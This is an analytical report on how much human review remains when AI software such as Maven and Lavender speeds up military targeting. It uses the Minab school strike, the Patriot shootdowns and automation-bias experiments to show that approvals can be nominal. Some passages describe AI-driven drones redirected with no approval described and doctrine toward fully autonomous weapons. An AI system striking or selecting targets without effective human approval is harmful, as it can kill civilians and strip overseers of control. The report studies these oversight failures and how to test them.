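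The commander's approval makes H at least one for the plan. But the commander approved the plan before any drone had found the vehicle. Fury later redirected the drones, and that new output needs its own count. Scout AI describes no approval after the redirection. H for the new output was one if the supervising operator had the time and authority to call the drones off, and zero if the operator could only watch.

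Scout AI ran this test on ground it had chosen and does not report the number of failed attempts. If the company's account is accurate, the video shows that the software worked at least once.

| | Who approves | Status | H | S | T | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor simulation | Nobody | Simulation of defense | 0 | 2, automatic | Up to 290 simulated seconds | None |
| Agent Network | Commander | In development | At least 1 | No evidence | No evidence | A |
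| Drone contest | No evidence | Live tests, results unpublished | No evidence | At least 1, automatic | No evidence | A |
| Scout AI, original plan | Commander | Company demonstration | At least 1 | At least 1, automatic | No evidence | D |
| Scout AI, redirected drones | No evidence | Company demonstration | No evidence | At least 1, automatic | No evidence | D |

The simulation has no grade because it doesn't describe a real military workflow. The two A grades apply to official descriptions of what the programs should do. None of the sources gives a measured time from a model's output to a real weapon effect.

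### When there is no time to ask

The case for leaving people out of the decision is strongest in missile defense. If the model in the interceptor simulation revised its assignments every two seconds, it would produce 145 sets in 290 seconds. A supervisor who spent five seconds on each set would need about 12 minutes, and the missiles would have landed long before then. Requiring approval for each set could get people at the defended sites killed.

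Commanders can still decide when to switch such a system on, which area it defends and what kinds of object it may attack. These limits work fairly well because few other objects fly toward a base at the speed of a missile. But they don't remove the risk of shooting down friendly aircraft. In 2003, a Patriot crew shot down an allied Tornado.

The Pentagon has begun to apply the argument from speed more widely. In its revised targeting doctrine of April 2026, it warns that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The passage Bloomberg quotes doesn't limit the warning to missile defense.

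Lack of time rarely excuses poor review of a strike on a building. The warehouse by the river will almost certainly be there tomorrow, and the doctrine's notional timeline gives the staff 72 hours to plan a strike on it. If the target is a person in a house, they may leave before the strike, but a commander who waits usually risks only a missed opportunity, whereas a missile crew that waits may lose the base. A staff with 340 targets to strike in a day may not have time to review each one properly, but the commander chose that pace and can slow it down.

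The launcher under the bridge is harder to classify. If it is about to fire at a city, destroying it protects people just as an interceptor would. But to make that case, the staff need evidence about the launcher, such as signs that its crew are preparing to fire. The software's speed is irrelevant. If the staff expect the launcher to stay for 20 minutes and the aircraft needs eight to reach it, they have 12 minutes to ask questions, even if the model chose the aircraft in two seconds.

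## How merged software shortens the path

If the staff decide to hit the launcher under the bridge with a ground-fired rocket, they may spend several of their 12 minutes typing. When the target database, the weapon-pairing program and the artillery computer don't share data, someone has to read the coordinates off one screen and enter them on the next. Maven puts much of this work on one platform, so the coordinates can transfer without being retyped. This saves time, but it may also remove a person who would have noticed a mistake.

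### What a person adds by copying

Copying target coordinates by hand is risky. Someone who types a latitude of 31.4512 as 31.4152 moves the strike by about four kilometers. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology about Maven's development, describes targeting without Maven as manual and open to error at every stage, from collecting data to granting permission, but gives no error rate.

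Unconnected programs cause other mistakes too. Vice Admiral Michael Boyle warned that services with separate plans could attack the same target two or three times, according to Defense One's *Targeting time shrinks from minutes to seconds in Army experiment* (2024).

But a person who copies a target also has to look at it. A clerk may notice that the coordinates are in a lake, or remember that the targeted truck broke down last week. Whether the step is worth keeping depends on how many errors the clerk catches and adds. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 targets arrive wrong and the clerk catches five of them. If the clerk also mistypes one target in 100, that adds about ten errors, and the step does more harm than good. At one in 1,000, it adds only about one, and automating the step would remove a useful check. These rates are invented, but a headquarters could measure its own.

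Others can also catch a mistyped coordinate more easily than a wrong reason for the attack. The coordinate may point to an empty field, which a crew with a camera would notice, but the wrong reason looks the same on every screen.

### The same strike on two kinds of software

In a hypothetical version of the rocket strike, five people can stop it: the analyst who accepts the model's proposal, the officer who validates it, the commander who approves it, the operator who enters it into the artillery computer, and the rocket crew. Together they have 13 minutes for review. With separate programs, people retype the target three times, which takes another 12 minutes. Preparation and flight take another five minutes.

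| | Separate programs | One platform | One platform, no operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| S | 3, manual | 2, automatic | 2, automatic |
| T | 30 minutes | 18 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Available for review | 13 minutes (43%) | 13 minutes (72%) | 11 minutes (69%) |

The two remaining handoffs run from the model to the platform and from the platform to the artillery computer. In the middle column, the staff save 12 minutes without losing any review time. In the last column, they save only two more minutes and lose a decision point. The share of T available for review still looks much better than with separate programs, so the analyst should report the minutes as well.

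Maven can already make that last transfer. By 2023 it had generated fire missions in Qatar through the Army's artillery fire-control software, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Sandboxx does not say whether an operator had to accept each mission, so H could have stayed the same or fallen by one.

The person removed from the path may have been checking something other than the target. At Project Convergence, a series of Army technology experiments, the Army sped up targeting partly by classifying less of its data as secret. Soldiers could then send it to allies "without routing data through a human", in Defense One's words. If that human could block a transfer, H falls by one on any route through an ally's launcher, even though that person was checking for secrets and may never have caught a wrong target.

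In the 2023 Scarlet Dragon Oasis exercise, AI extracted the useful information from a scan, which saved the time a team would have spent on measuring, Air Force Major Joseph Hamilton said, according to the U.S. Army's *America's Contingency Corps leverages data to advance joint force readiness*. A team that measures a target's position has a good opportunity to notice that the target is the wrong building. If the team members could only report a number, though, removing them doesn't change H, so the count doesn't reflect the lost opportunity to catch the error.

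### From 743 minutes to less than one

The best-known timings come from Scarlet Dragon, the exercise series in which the 18th Airborne Corps helped develop Maven. Units practice finding targets, checking that they are lawful, assigning them to a weapon and firing at them. In the first exercise, in December 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images of Fort Liberty, North Carolina. The system passed the data to a Marine missile launcher, which hit the tank.

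Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that the time for this "digital target pass" fell from 743 minutes to under a minute by August 2024. MeriTalk (2024) gives the same figures, but both outlets were covering one speech by Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, so the two reports count as a single grade B claim.

Neither article defines when the pass starts or ends. If the first figure includes the search for the tank and the second covers only the transmission, much of the improvement comes from measuring a shorter task. An inflatable tank in the open also has nothing nearby to protect and involves no disputed intelligence. Cogbill said a human remains in the loop "to be that override if the AI starts to stray". An override could mean the system waits for approval or that it proceeds unless someone objects.

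In October 2021, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps' work on AI targeting, described a recent test in which the software searched about 700 square kilometers of imagery and showed an analyst where to look. The work took about an hour instead of more than 320 minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. This is the time people take to find a target, so it isn't directly comparable to Cogbill's figures.

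Combat timings are vaguer. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses a US targeting cell that passed locations to Ukraine in 2022. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, says the Ukrainians sometimes responded within seconds of the Americans finding a target. The table also includes Cameron Stanley's claims to Congress and an air defense figure from the U.S. Army's *I Corps validates multi-domain fires during Operation Courage Lethality*.

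| Date | Setting | What the figure covers | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2024 | Exercise | Digital target pass | 743 minutes | Under 1 minute | Army Times |
| 2021 | Test | Finding targets in imagery | Over 320 minutes | About 1 hour | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| 2020 to 2024 | Exercise | Some targeting processes at Project Convergence | Minutes | Seconds | Defense One |
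| 2026 | Exercise | Detection to decision in base air defense | Not given | About 7 seconds | U.S. Army |
| 2022 | Combat claim | American find to Ukrainian response | Not given | Seconds, at best | Bateman and Manson |
| 2026 | Combat claim | Synchronizing targeting at Central Command | Weeks | Hours | Stanley |
| 2026 | Combat claim | "Targeting timelines" | Days | Seconds | Stanley |

None of these figures can serve as T, because none measures the time from a language model's output to a weapon effect. Language models probably contributed little to the Scarlet Dragon figures. In November 2024, three months after Cogbill's speech, Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks, according to CSIS. The drop from 743 minutes to under one probably came from computer vision and from connecting the programs.

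### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The staffing figure that appears most often also comes from Scarlet Dragon. Probasco reports that about 20 people in the corps' targeting cell matched the performance of the more than 2,000 staff in the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison is based on interviews and observation between June 2023 and February 2024, and Probasco doesn't specify how performance was measured.

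The figure also compares an exercise with a war. The 2003 staff worked on real targets that had civilians nearby and that the enemy tried to hide. Some of the 2,000 may have done work that an exercise doesn't need. The figure is good evidence that Maven saves a lot of labor, but not that a wartime headquarters could manage with 1% of its staff.

Later accounts drop the qualifications. Sandboxx quotes Chad Wahlquist, a Palantir architect, who recalled seeing statistics in which targeting normally took 2,000 intelligence officers and "now that's 20". His numbers match the exercise result, so he was probably repeating it rather than providing separate evidence.

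In Probasco's study, 1,000 decisions an hour is an Army goal, and the count includes decisions to dismiss a target. Sandboxx presents the figure as the number of targets Maven can nominate in an hour. At 1,000 decisions an hour, a commander deciding alone would have 3.6 seconds for each, less than the five-second cutoff below which an approval is nominal. If 20 people split the work, they would average 72 seconds per decision.

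Public figures for what Maven has achieved are lower. CSIS describes 1,000 targets in a day as ten times what was possible before Maven, which implies an earlier rate of about 100 a day, or four an hour. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson says that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day (about 42 an hour) before it included language models and 5,000 (about 208 an hour) afterward. "Process" could mean anything from displaying a target to preparing a strike on it.

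### The pace in Iran

In the war with Iran, US forces struck 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86.4 seconds. Terrill cites defense officials who said US forces used Maven to find and bomb over 2,000 separate targets in the war's first 96 hours, an average of at least one every 172.8 seconds.

These intervals set a limit on review time. If N targets pass through a headquarters in a period W, and k teams review them in parallel, the teams have k × W of working time between them. The average review therefore cannot exceed:

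k × W / N

The limit is k times W / N, the interval between targets. At the first day's rate, ten teams have at most 14.4 minutes for each target. At the average rate over the first 96 hours, they have at most 28.8 minutes. Both figures are high because they assume that every team works without a break.

The formula applies separately to each decision point. Ten teams of analysts may have 14.4 minutes per target, but if all 1,000 targets then go to one commander, the commander has 86.4 seconds for each. Adding analysts would not give the commander more time. The commander could delegate some approvals, which raises k at that step but leaves more decisions to junior officers. No public source gives k for any step in the Iran campaign, so outsiders cannot calculate the real limit.

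The averages also hide a sharp drop after the first day. WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* reports a Central Command count that implies only about 250 targets were struck on the second day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives 5,500 by 11 March, and the Arms Control Association cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in 38 days. Most of these figures are rounded minimums, so the intervals below are approximate.

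| Period | Targets struck in the period | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1.4 minutes |
| Second 24 hours | 250 | 5.8 minutes |
| Next 48 hours | 750 | 3.8 minutes |
| Next week, to 11 March | 3,500 | 2.9 minutes |
| Rest of the 38 days | 7,500 | 5 minutes |

The first day was fast partly because the staff had prepared many of its targets before the war. If they had already reviewed 900 of the 1,000 targets, only 100 would have needed a full review that day, and ten teams could have spent up to 144 minutes on each. The other 900 would still have needed a check that nothing had changed, as the strike on the school in Minab that day showed.

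Advance preparation explains less of the targeting rate as a war goes on. Manson points out that many targets in Iran would have been moving or would not have been on any list beforehand. The rates after the first day are therefore a better guide to the pressure on reviewers, although nobody has published the share of new targets.

It is also unclear what the counts include. Rudaw and Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* cite the same statement by Admiral Cooper, but Rudaw attributes the nearly 2,000 targets in under 100 hours to US forces, while Kurdistan24 attributes them to US and Israeli forces together. The number of targets can also differ from the number of strikes. The Inquirer reports that Israel carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets.

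The sources also disagree on what Maven contributed. The officials Terrill cites say they used it to identify the targets they bombed, while Responsible Statecraft relays a *Washington Post* figure of "hundreds" of proposals before the first attack. If only hundreds of the first 1,000 targets came from Maven, people or older databases supplied the rest. Review time would be just as limited, because staff had to review every target whatever its source.

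### Where the saved time went

Speed has military value. Heather Penny, an F-16 pilot cited by Sandboxx, says F-16 pilots in past Middle East wars sometimes circled for hours while analysts and commanders worked out whether they could strike. A target can move in that time, and the enemy can shoot down the drone watching it.

Faster software could also improve review. In the invented rocket strike, the platform saves 12 minutes of typing. If the launcher is staying for half an hour anyway, the staff could use those minutes to reread the intercepted message, nearly doubling their review time. A real headquarters may save much more time, if Drew Cukor's 97% estimate for data gathering is right.

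The best public evidence that people can effectively check software's output is O'Callaghan's 2021 test. People working alone were about 85% precise and the software alone was 44% precise, but people who checked the software's findings exceeded 95%, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. They were also about five times faster. But the test involved finding objects in images, and those results are easier to check than a language model's text.

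A more accurate process can still produce more errors in total if the staff use the time to process more targets. At 85% accuracy, 100 identifications contain 15 errors, while at 95%, 1,000 identifications contain 50. Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers at Newcastle University, argues in *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) that AI multiplies error by orders of magnitude. O'Callaghan's figures don't support an increase that large, and later reviewers should catch some of the 50 errors.

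A headquarters can also use the saved time to cut staff. If 20 people really replaced 2,000 and handled the same number of targets in the same period, the working time per target would fall by 99%. Much of the time cut would have been spent typing and searching, but probably not all of it.

There is little evidence about what people do with the time they gain. CSIS states that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", because users can validate the labels that its AI produces. But being able to check the labels doesn't show that users do so. GZERO Media relays Manson's account of an Army artillery targeter who began as a skeptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the software had flagged each target. One targeter can't represent a whole force, but the account is more direct than any evidence for the opposing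 view.

The same figures give a better reason for optimism. If Maven could process 5,000 targets a day and US forces struck an average of about 340, software speed probably didn't limit the campaign, and staff could have spent longer on each target without slowing the bombing. They may even have done so, if "process" includes the thousands of targets they looked at and rejected.

Maven's records could probably show whether the time saved went to judgment. With eight or nine separate systems, it would have been hard to reconstruct who looked at a target and for how long. A single platform can log when each person opened a folder, which sources they read and whether they refused. If reviewers spent longer on each target and opened the original reports more often after the programs merged, they used the saved time for judgment. The Pentagon has not published such a comparison.

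## When several approvals fail together

A log of who opened a target folder, and for how long, could show that every reviewer took the job seriously, but it would be less useful for showing whether they could all make the same mistake. If seven people can stop a planned strike on a warehouse instead of three, whether the process is safer depends on how likely the extra four are to notice something the first three missed.

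### Three reviewers and one wrong target

Suppose three people review a target that should not be on the list, and each misses such an error 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, meaning that one person's miss does not affect the chance of another's, all three miss the error 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time, so one in 1,000 wrong targets would pass all three reviews.

Reviewers who share a screen and a deadline are unlikely to be independent. Nuclear engineers have the same problem with control room staff who check each other's work. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann offered them a way to estimate it in the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published as NUREG/CR-1278. If N is a reviewer's ordinary miss rate, the miss rate after a colleague has already missed the error is:

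- (1 + 19N) / 20 for low dependence
- (1 + 6N) / 7 for moderate dependence
- (1 + N) / 2 for high dependence
- 1 for complete dependence

The first formula equals 1/20 + (19/20) × N. One time in 20, the second reviewer repeats the first one's miss, and otherwise judges the target independently. The repeat happens one time in seven under moderate dependence and half the time under high dependence.

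With N at 10%, the results are:

| Dependence | Next reviewer's miss rate after a miss | All three miss | Wrong targets approved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.1% | 1 |
| Low | 14.5% | 0.21% | 2 |
| Moderate | 22.9% | 0.52% | 5 |
| High | 55% | 3.0% | 30 |
| Complete | 100% | 10% | 100 |

These numbers are illustrative. Swain and Guttmann chose the fractions by judgment, with power plants in mind, and no published study has measured dependence between the people who approve targets.

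Even so, H is a poor safety score under these equations. Seven highly dependent reviewers all miss a wrong target about 0.28% of the time, which is worse than three reviewers with low dependence. Dependence also reduces the benefit of better training. If training cuts everyone's miss rate from 10% to 1%, three independent reviewers let through 1,000 times fewer wrong targets, but three highly dependent ones let through only about 12 times fewer, because the second and third still miss about half of what gets past the person before them.

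Reviewers can also fail together without influencing each other. Suppose that nine out of ten wrong targets have a flaw that any reviewer would spot, and the tenth has a flaw that appears nowhere in the folder. Each reviewer misses the same 10% of the errors, so adding a second or third reviewer doesn't catch any more of them.

### The school in Minab

The Minab target had a flaw of this kind. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, had by then ordered a fuller administrative investigation, which can become the basis for disciplinary action.

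The Pentagon had not released the results by mid-October, although officials described the report as nearly complete. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites sources who said senior officials intended to wait until after the elections. Most of what the public knows about the investigation therefore comes from unnamed officials, so it gets a C.

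The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg investigation. The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. New walls and entrances had separated it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image shows painted walls and a soccer pitch, but the US record still listed the site as a Guard facility. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites the *Times* finding that Central Command officers created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The old records came from two Pentagon databases, MIDB and its intended replacement, MARS, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

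Officials told Bloomberg that the site went through the usual multi-stage review, but no public source confirms that all the usual reviewers looked at it. The table lists the known and probable chances to catch the error.

| Chance to catch the error | What happened | Relied on the old record? |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's note on changes to the site, 2019 | Stayed in a system with no connection to the main database | No |
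| Alerts that target records were out of date | Commanders set them aside | No, they flagged its age |
| Satellite images | Staff reportedly used images about seven years old | Partly |
| Civilian harm specialists | Did not review the site | No |
| Validation, legal advice and commanders' approval | The site stayed on the list as a Guard facility | Yes (inferred) |
| Missile crew | Fired at the coordinates they received | Yes (inferred) |

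The last two rows contain most of the decision points in the doctrine, but they offered the least protection. A commander who asks whether a Guard naval facility is a lawful target will get a correct answer, but the question assumes that the site is one. A Tomahawk crew fires from too far away to see a playground at the target. The first four checks could have exposed the error because they used information other than the site's label.

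The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a *New York Times* report that the staff's seven-year-old images did not show the school, but commercial images from 2018 clearly do. The staff's images may have been older than reported, or the people who looked at them may have seen a walled building next to a base and had no reason to think it was a school.

The accounts of the warnings are also hard to reconcile. According to Bloomberg's sources, some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale information. CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did flag old records, and that commanders in a hurry overrode the alerts (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in one system while other staff waited for them in another.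 But the first blames staff for trusting software to do something it didn't do, while the second blames commanders for putting speed ahead of alerts that worked.

If CNN's version is right, one of the approvals may have been effective by the definition used here, even though it didn't prevent the mistake. The commanders had the authority to refuse and knew the records were old. They were short of time mainly because of a schedule their own side had set. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit pre-planned targets is different from a rush in response to an attack.

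The most interesting missing check is the review by civilian harm specialists, which was optional but had become routine. Defense Secretary Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one, and commanders had also decided to leave the team out of planning. The officials were unsure whether its review would have caught the error. But the team would at least have started with a different question, because these teams map the civilians around a target.

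Even after the strike, the Defense Intelligence Agency did not carry out the third and most thorough phase of its usual review, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. One source said Central Command had blocked anyone from looking into the matter. A US official replied that the Pentagon's investigation was meant to replace that phase.

No public evidence shows that a language model summarized, proposed or ranked the Minab target. "The AI in Maven" could mean computer vision, a search tool or Claude. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* also notes that the reporting does not establish that any AI system decided to attack the school by itself. H is blank for Minab because the count has to start from a language model's output. The case is still evidence about approvals, and a language model that had read the same record would probably have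 repeated the mistake.

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two US strikes in Afghanistan, a 2015 strike on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians. Both happened before the Pentagon had language models on its classified networks, which supports her view that the institution is the problem. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes former officials who similarly say that the systems largely did what their programmers intended and that people may be unable to keep up.

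In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. In its report, which is not binding, the mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure went beyond negligence.

### How many people died

Published death tolls for Minab range from 156 to 182. The best-supported minimum is 157 people, including 123 children, all 13 or younger. It comes from Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties and identified all 157 by name.

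The higher figures mostly come from early Iranian statements. Iranian authorities gave the *New York Times* a toll of at least 175 in March. Another early total was 168, but the county prosecutor lowered it to 156 in April after detailed investigations. An Iranian health spokesman had said rescuers could not at first identify about 40% of the bodies, so some may well have been counted twice. The prosecutor's total consists of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a fetus.

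The highest figure, 182, is the sum of the "168 children and 14 teachers" that CNN attributed to Iranian state media in July. Someone probably mistook the old total of 168 for the number of children and added teachers to it. The Minab school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs, though many reports call it a girls' school. Of the 120 pupils on the prosecutor's list, 73 were boys.

### Twenty seconds for each name

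Unlike the reviewers in Minab, who lacked the fact that mattered, reviewers in Gaza hardly looked for it, according to Israeli intelligence officers. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site Local Call that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Lavender, which was not a language model, scored people by how closely their data resembled that of known militants.

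Abraham's six sources were unnamed, so their account gets a C. They said an officer typically spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army knew from checking a sample by hand that the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

If that rate held across all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong. Checking for a man's voice or name would catch a woman the system had marked, but it could not distinguish a militant from a male police officer or a man who had inherited a militant's phone. Adding a second officer with another 20 seconds and the same instruction would raise H by one, but that officer would miss nearly all the same errors.

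The Israeli army denied this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Such a requirement is compatible with the officers' account, because an army can require an examination that its officers don't have time to carry out. If the officers' account is accurate, their approvals were nominal, because 20 seconds is too short to read an intelligence file.

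### The Patriot shootdowns

The problem is much older than Maven. On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the aircraft's identification signal did not reach the battery. The classification and the signal should have been two separate checks, but without the signal, the battery's crew had only the classification to go on.

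A Patriot battery also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. Paul Scharre describes this in *Army of None* (2018). The system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution, but the battery was in its automatic firing mode, so the launchers fired once they were ready. Someone counting decisions from the written procedure might have credited that officer with a decision to shoot, although the officer thought that decision was still to come.

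In a 2005 review of the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board found that the system's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. If so, the crews deferred to the software partly because of their training, and another operator with the same training might not have saved either aircraft.

### How often people accept wrong advice

Experiments can measure this deference, which researchers call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes the usual distinction between errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the software didn't flag. Staff who waited for Maven to flag the Minab record would have made an error of omission, but most of the experiments below measure errors of commission.

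The best-known military study predates the current use of language models in targeting. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered some of them advice from a human analyst or an AI system and let them change their answers. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among people who knew more. A force that gives everyone an account and a short training course may therefore leave many of its people knowing just enough to rely on AI too much.

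The results of a newer experiment are more favorable to soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 1,592 members of the public. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, though the cadets' figure rests on only 20 cases. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice, so a headquarters staffed by such people would have the opposite problem to the one in Minab. However, the experiment did not test whether the cadets would notice a problem that the AI had failed to mention.

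Experts make these errors too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical specialists estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was not a language model. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the advice and moved their estimate across a 25% threshold. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560). But the 560 assessments include cases in which the advice was right, so the chance that a specialist gave way to wrong advice, which is the rate N represents, must have been higher.

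Time pressure left the 7% roughly unchanged but made the resulting errors larger. A hurried officer might therefore approve no more wrong targets than an unhurried one, but the mistakes could be worse.

Evidence on advice from language models is thinner. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors who received sound advice. If the whole gap came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases were about 24 points lower. The flawed advice lowered scores even though all 44 doctors had completed a course on using AI.

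*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested people who knew that the model was usually but not always right. After doing their own research online, they became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. Giving reviewers more time may therefore not fix review, since an analyst may spend an extra half hour looking for reports that support the model's sentence. Showing people arguments for both answers worked better in one of the paper's experiments, making them more accurate in cases the model had got wrong.

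Experiments like these may well exaggerate the danger. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real jobs. Officers who approve strikes are also experts, and they care about the result.

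The approvers may also be exhausted. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey of aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to think about. The paper adds that a language model's fluent explanations make its advice seem more credible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests that accountability also matters, so an officer who expects someone to examine a decision later may check it more carefully.

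These experiments also omit the second reviewer, testing one person with one source of advice. In a targeting process, an analyst reviews the model's proposal, and then an officer reviews the analyst's approval. Nobody knows how much the analyst's approval reduces the officer's scrutiny, and the dependence equations require that number.

### Signatures are cheap

Suppose a defense ministry requires an H of at least seven for every strike. A headquarters with four real reviewers could raise its H to seven within a week by having three more officers sign off without reviewing anything.

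Adding signatories could make strikes more dangerous. Three reviewers with high dependence and a 10% miss rate all miss a wrong target 3.0% of the time. If they relax because they think the new signatories will catch anything serious, and their miss rate rises to 20%, all three miss it 7.2% of the time, more than twice as often.

This objection to using H alone is correct, because the headquarters holds most of the evidence that an approval is nominal. Publishing separate counts instead of a single total would answer it. A headquarters with seven approvals might report two that tests have shown to be effective, one that is nominal and four that nobody has tested. Adding signatures would then increase only the number of untested approvals.

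The Minab case suggests that an approval can be effective against one kind of error, such as a mistyped coordinate, and useless against another, such as a third-hand report. A count of approvals should therefore list the errors each one could catch, such as a wrong location, a changed use or excessive harm to civilians. If six of the seven people can catch only a wrong location, a target whose use has changed has only one effective approval.

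### Testing whether an approval works

The most direct test is to plant errors. Some airport X-ray machines insert fictional images of weapons into images of real bags so supervisors can see how many the screeners catch. A headquarters could do the same with false target folders, in exercises or on a copy of the live system from which no order can reach a weapon. The folders should include errors that are hard to spot, such as stale records and third-hand reports, as well as obvious ones, such as coordinates in a lake.

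Planted errors can also be used to measure dependence between approvals. Suppose that two officers separately review the same 200 false targets and each misses 20. If their errors were independent, they should both miss about two of the same targets. If they both miss 11, the second officer misses 55% of what the first one missed, which is what the handbook's equation for high dependence predicts for an error rate of 10%. Some of the folders should also reach the second officer with a colleague's approval attached. If the second officer misses more false targets in those folders than in the others, seeing the approval is contributing to the errors.

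An officer who catches all of 30 planted errors could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%. To show that a whole chain misses fewer than one error in 1,000, testers would need to plant about 3,000 and have none get past everyone. Armies are unlikely to run a test that large on people, but a few hundred planted errors would be enough to tell high dependence between approvals from low.

Refusal rates are easy to collect because the software can already record them. If 5% of incoming targets are wrong and an officer catches 90% of those, the officer should refuse about 45 in every 1,000. An officer who refuses none may be approving everything, or may be receiving targets from excellent analysts who make few errors. Headquarters can tell these cases apart by planting errors among the targets, but not from the refusal rate alone. An officer can also raise the rate by refusing a few harmless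 entries each day to look careful, so headquarters should have other people re-examine samples of both refusals and approvals.

The last thing to check is where each reviewer's information comes from. If three people all read the same database record, their three approvals rest on one source. *Trusting the Tool* summarizes research finding that reviewers over-rely on software less when they are asked to reach their own view before seeing its recommendation. But an officer who decides first and uses only the old record will still conclude that the school is a naval facility.

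Independent evidence can be easy to get. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts propose automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. The Minab school operated openly, so this check might have flagged it. Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that reviews the underlying intelligence again and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the feature told Bloomberg that it has caught some anomalies.

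The feature's value depends on what it reads. If it rereads only the main database, it will share that database's errors. A version that could also search the system where the analyst left the 2019 note might have saved the school. The feature also gives staff more reason to expect Maven to flag stale records, so they may check fewer themselves. A headquarters could test this by planting the same stale records before and after it switches the feature on, and counting how many staff catch without the feature's help.

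## Which decision points the rules require

A headquarters may want to drop an approval because tests show that it never catches any problems, or to save ten minutes even though the approval is useful. Whether it can depends on who required the approval. The people who could remove an approval range from members of Congress to the software administrator who manages accounts and settings in Maven.

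| Who | What they could remove | Public example |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Approvals that exist because of a law | None known |
| President | Approvals that belong to the president or depend on Pentagon policy | A 2026 order to update the policy on autonomous weapons |
| Defense secretary | Approvals that belong to the secretary, and reviews of weapons before anyone uses them | A 2026 memo that shortens reviews of counter-drone weapons |
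| Commander | Most approvals between a model's output and a strike | Delegated engagement authority |
| Supplier | Confirmation steps in its own product | None known |
| Software administrator | Confirmation steps, alerts and permissions that depend on settings | None known |

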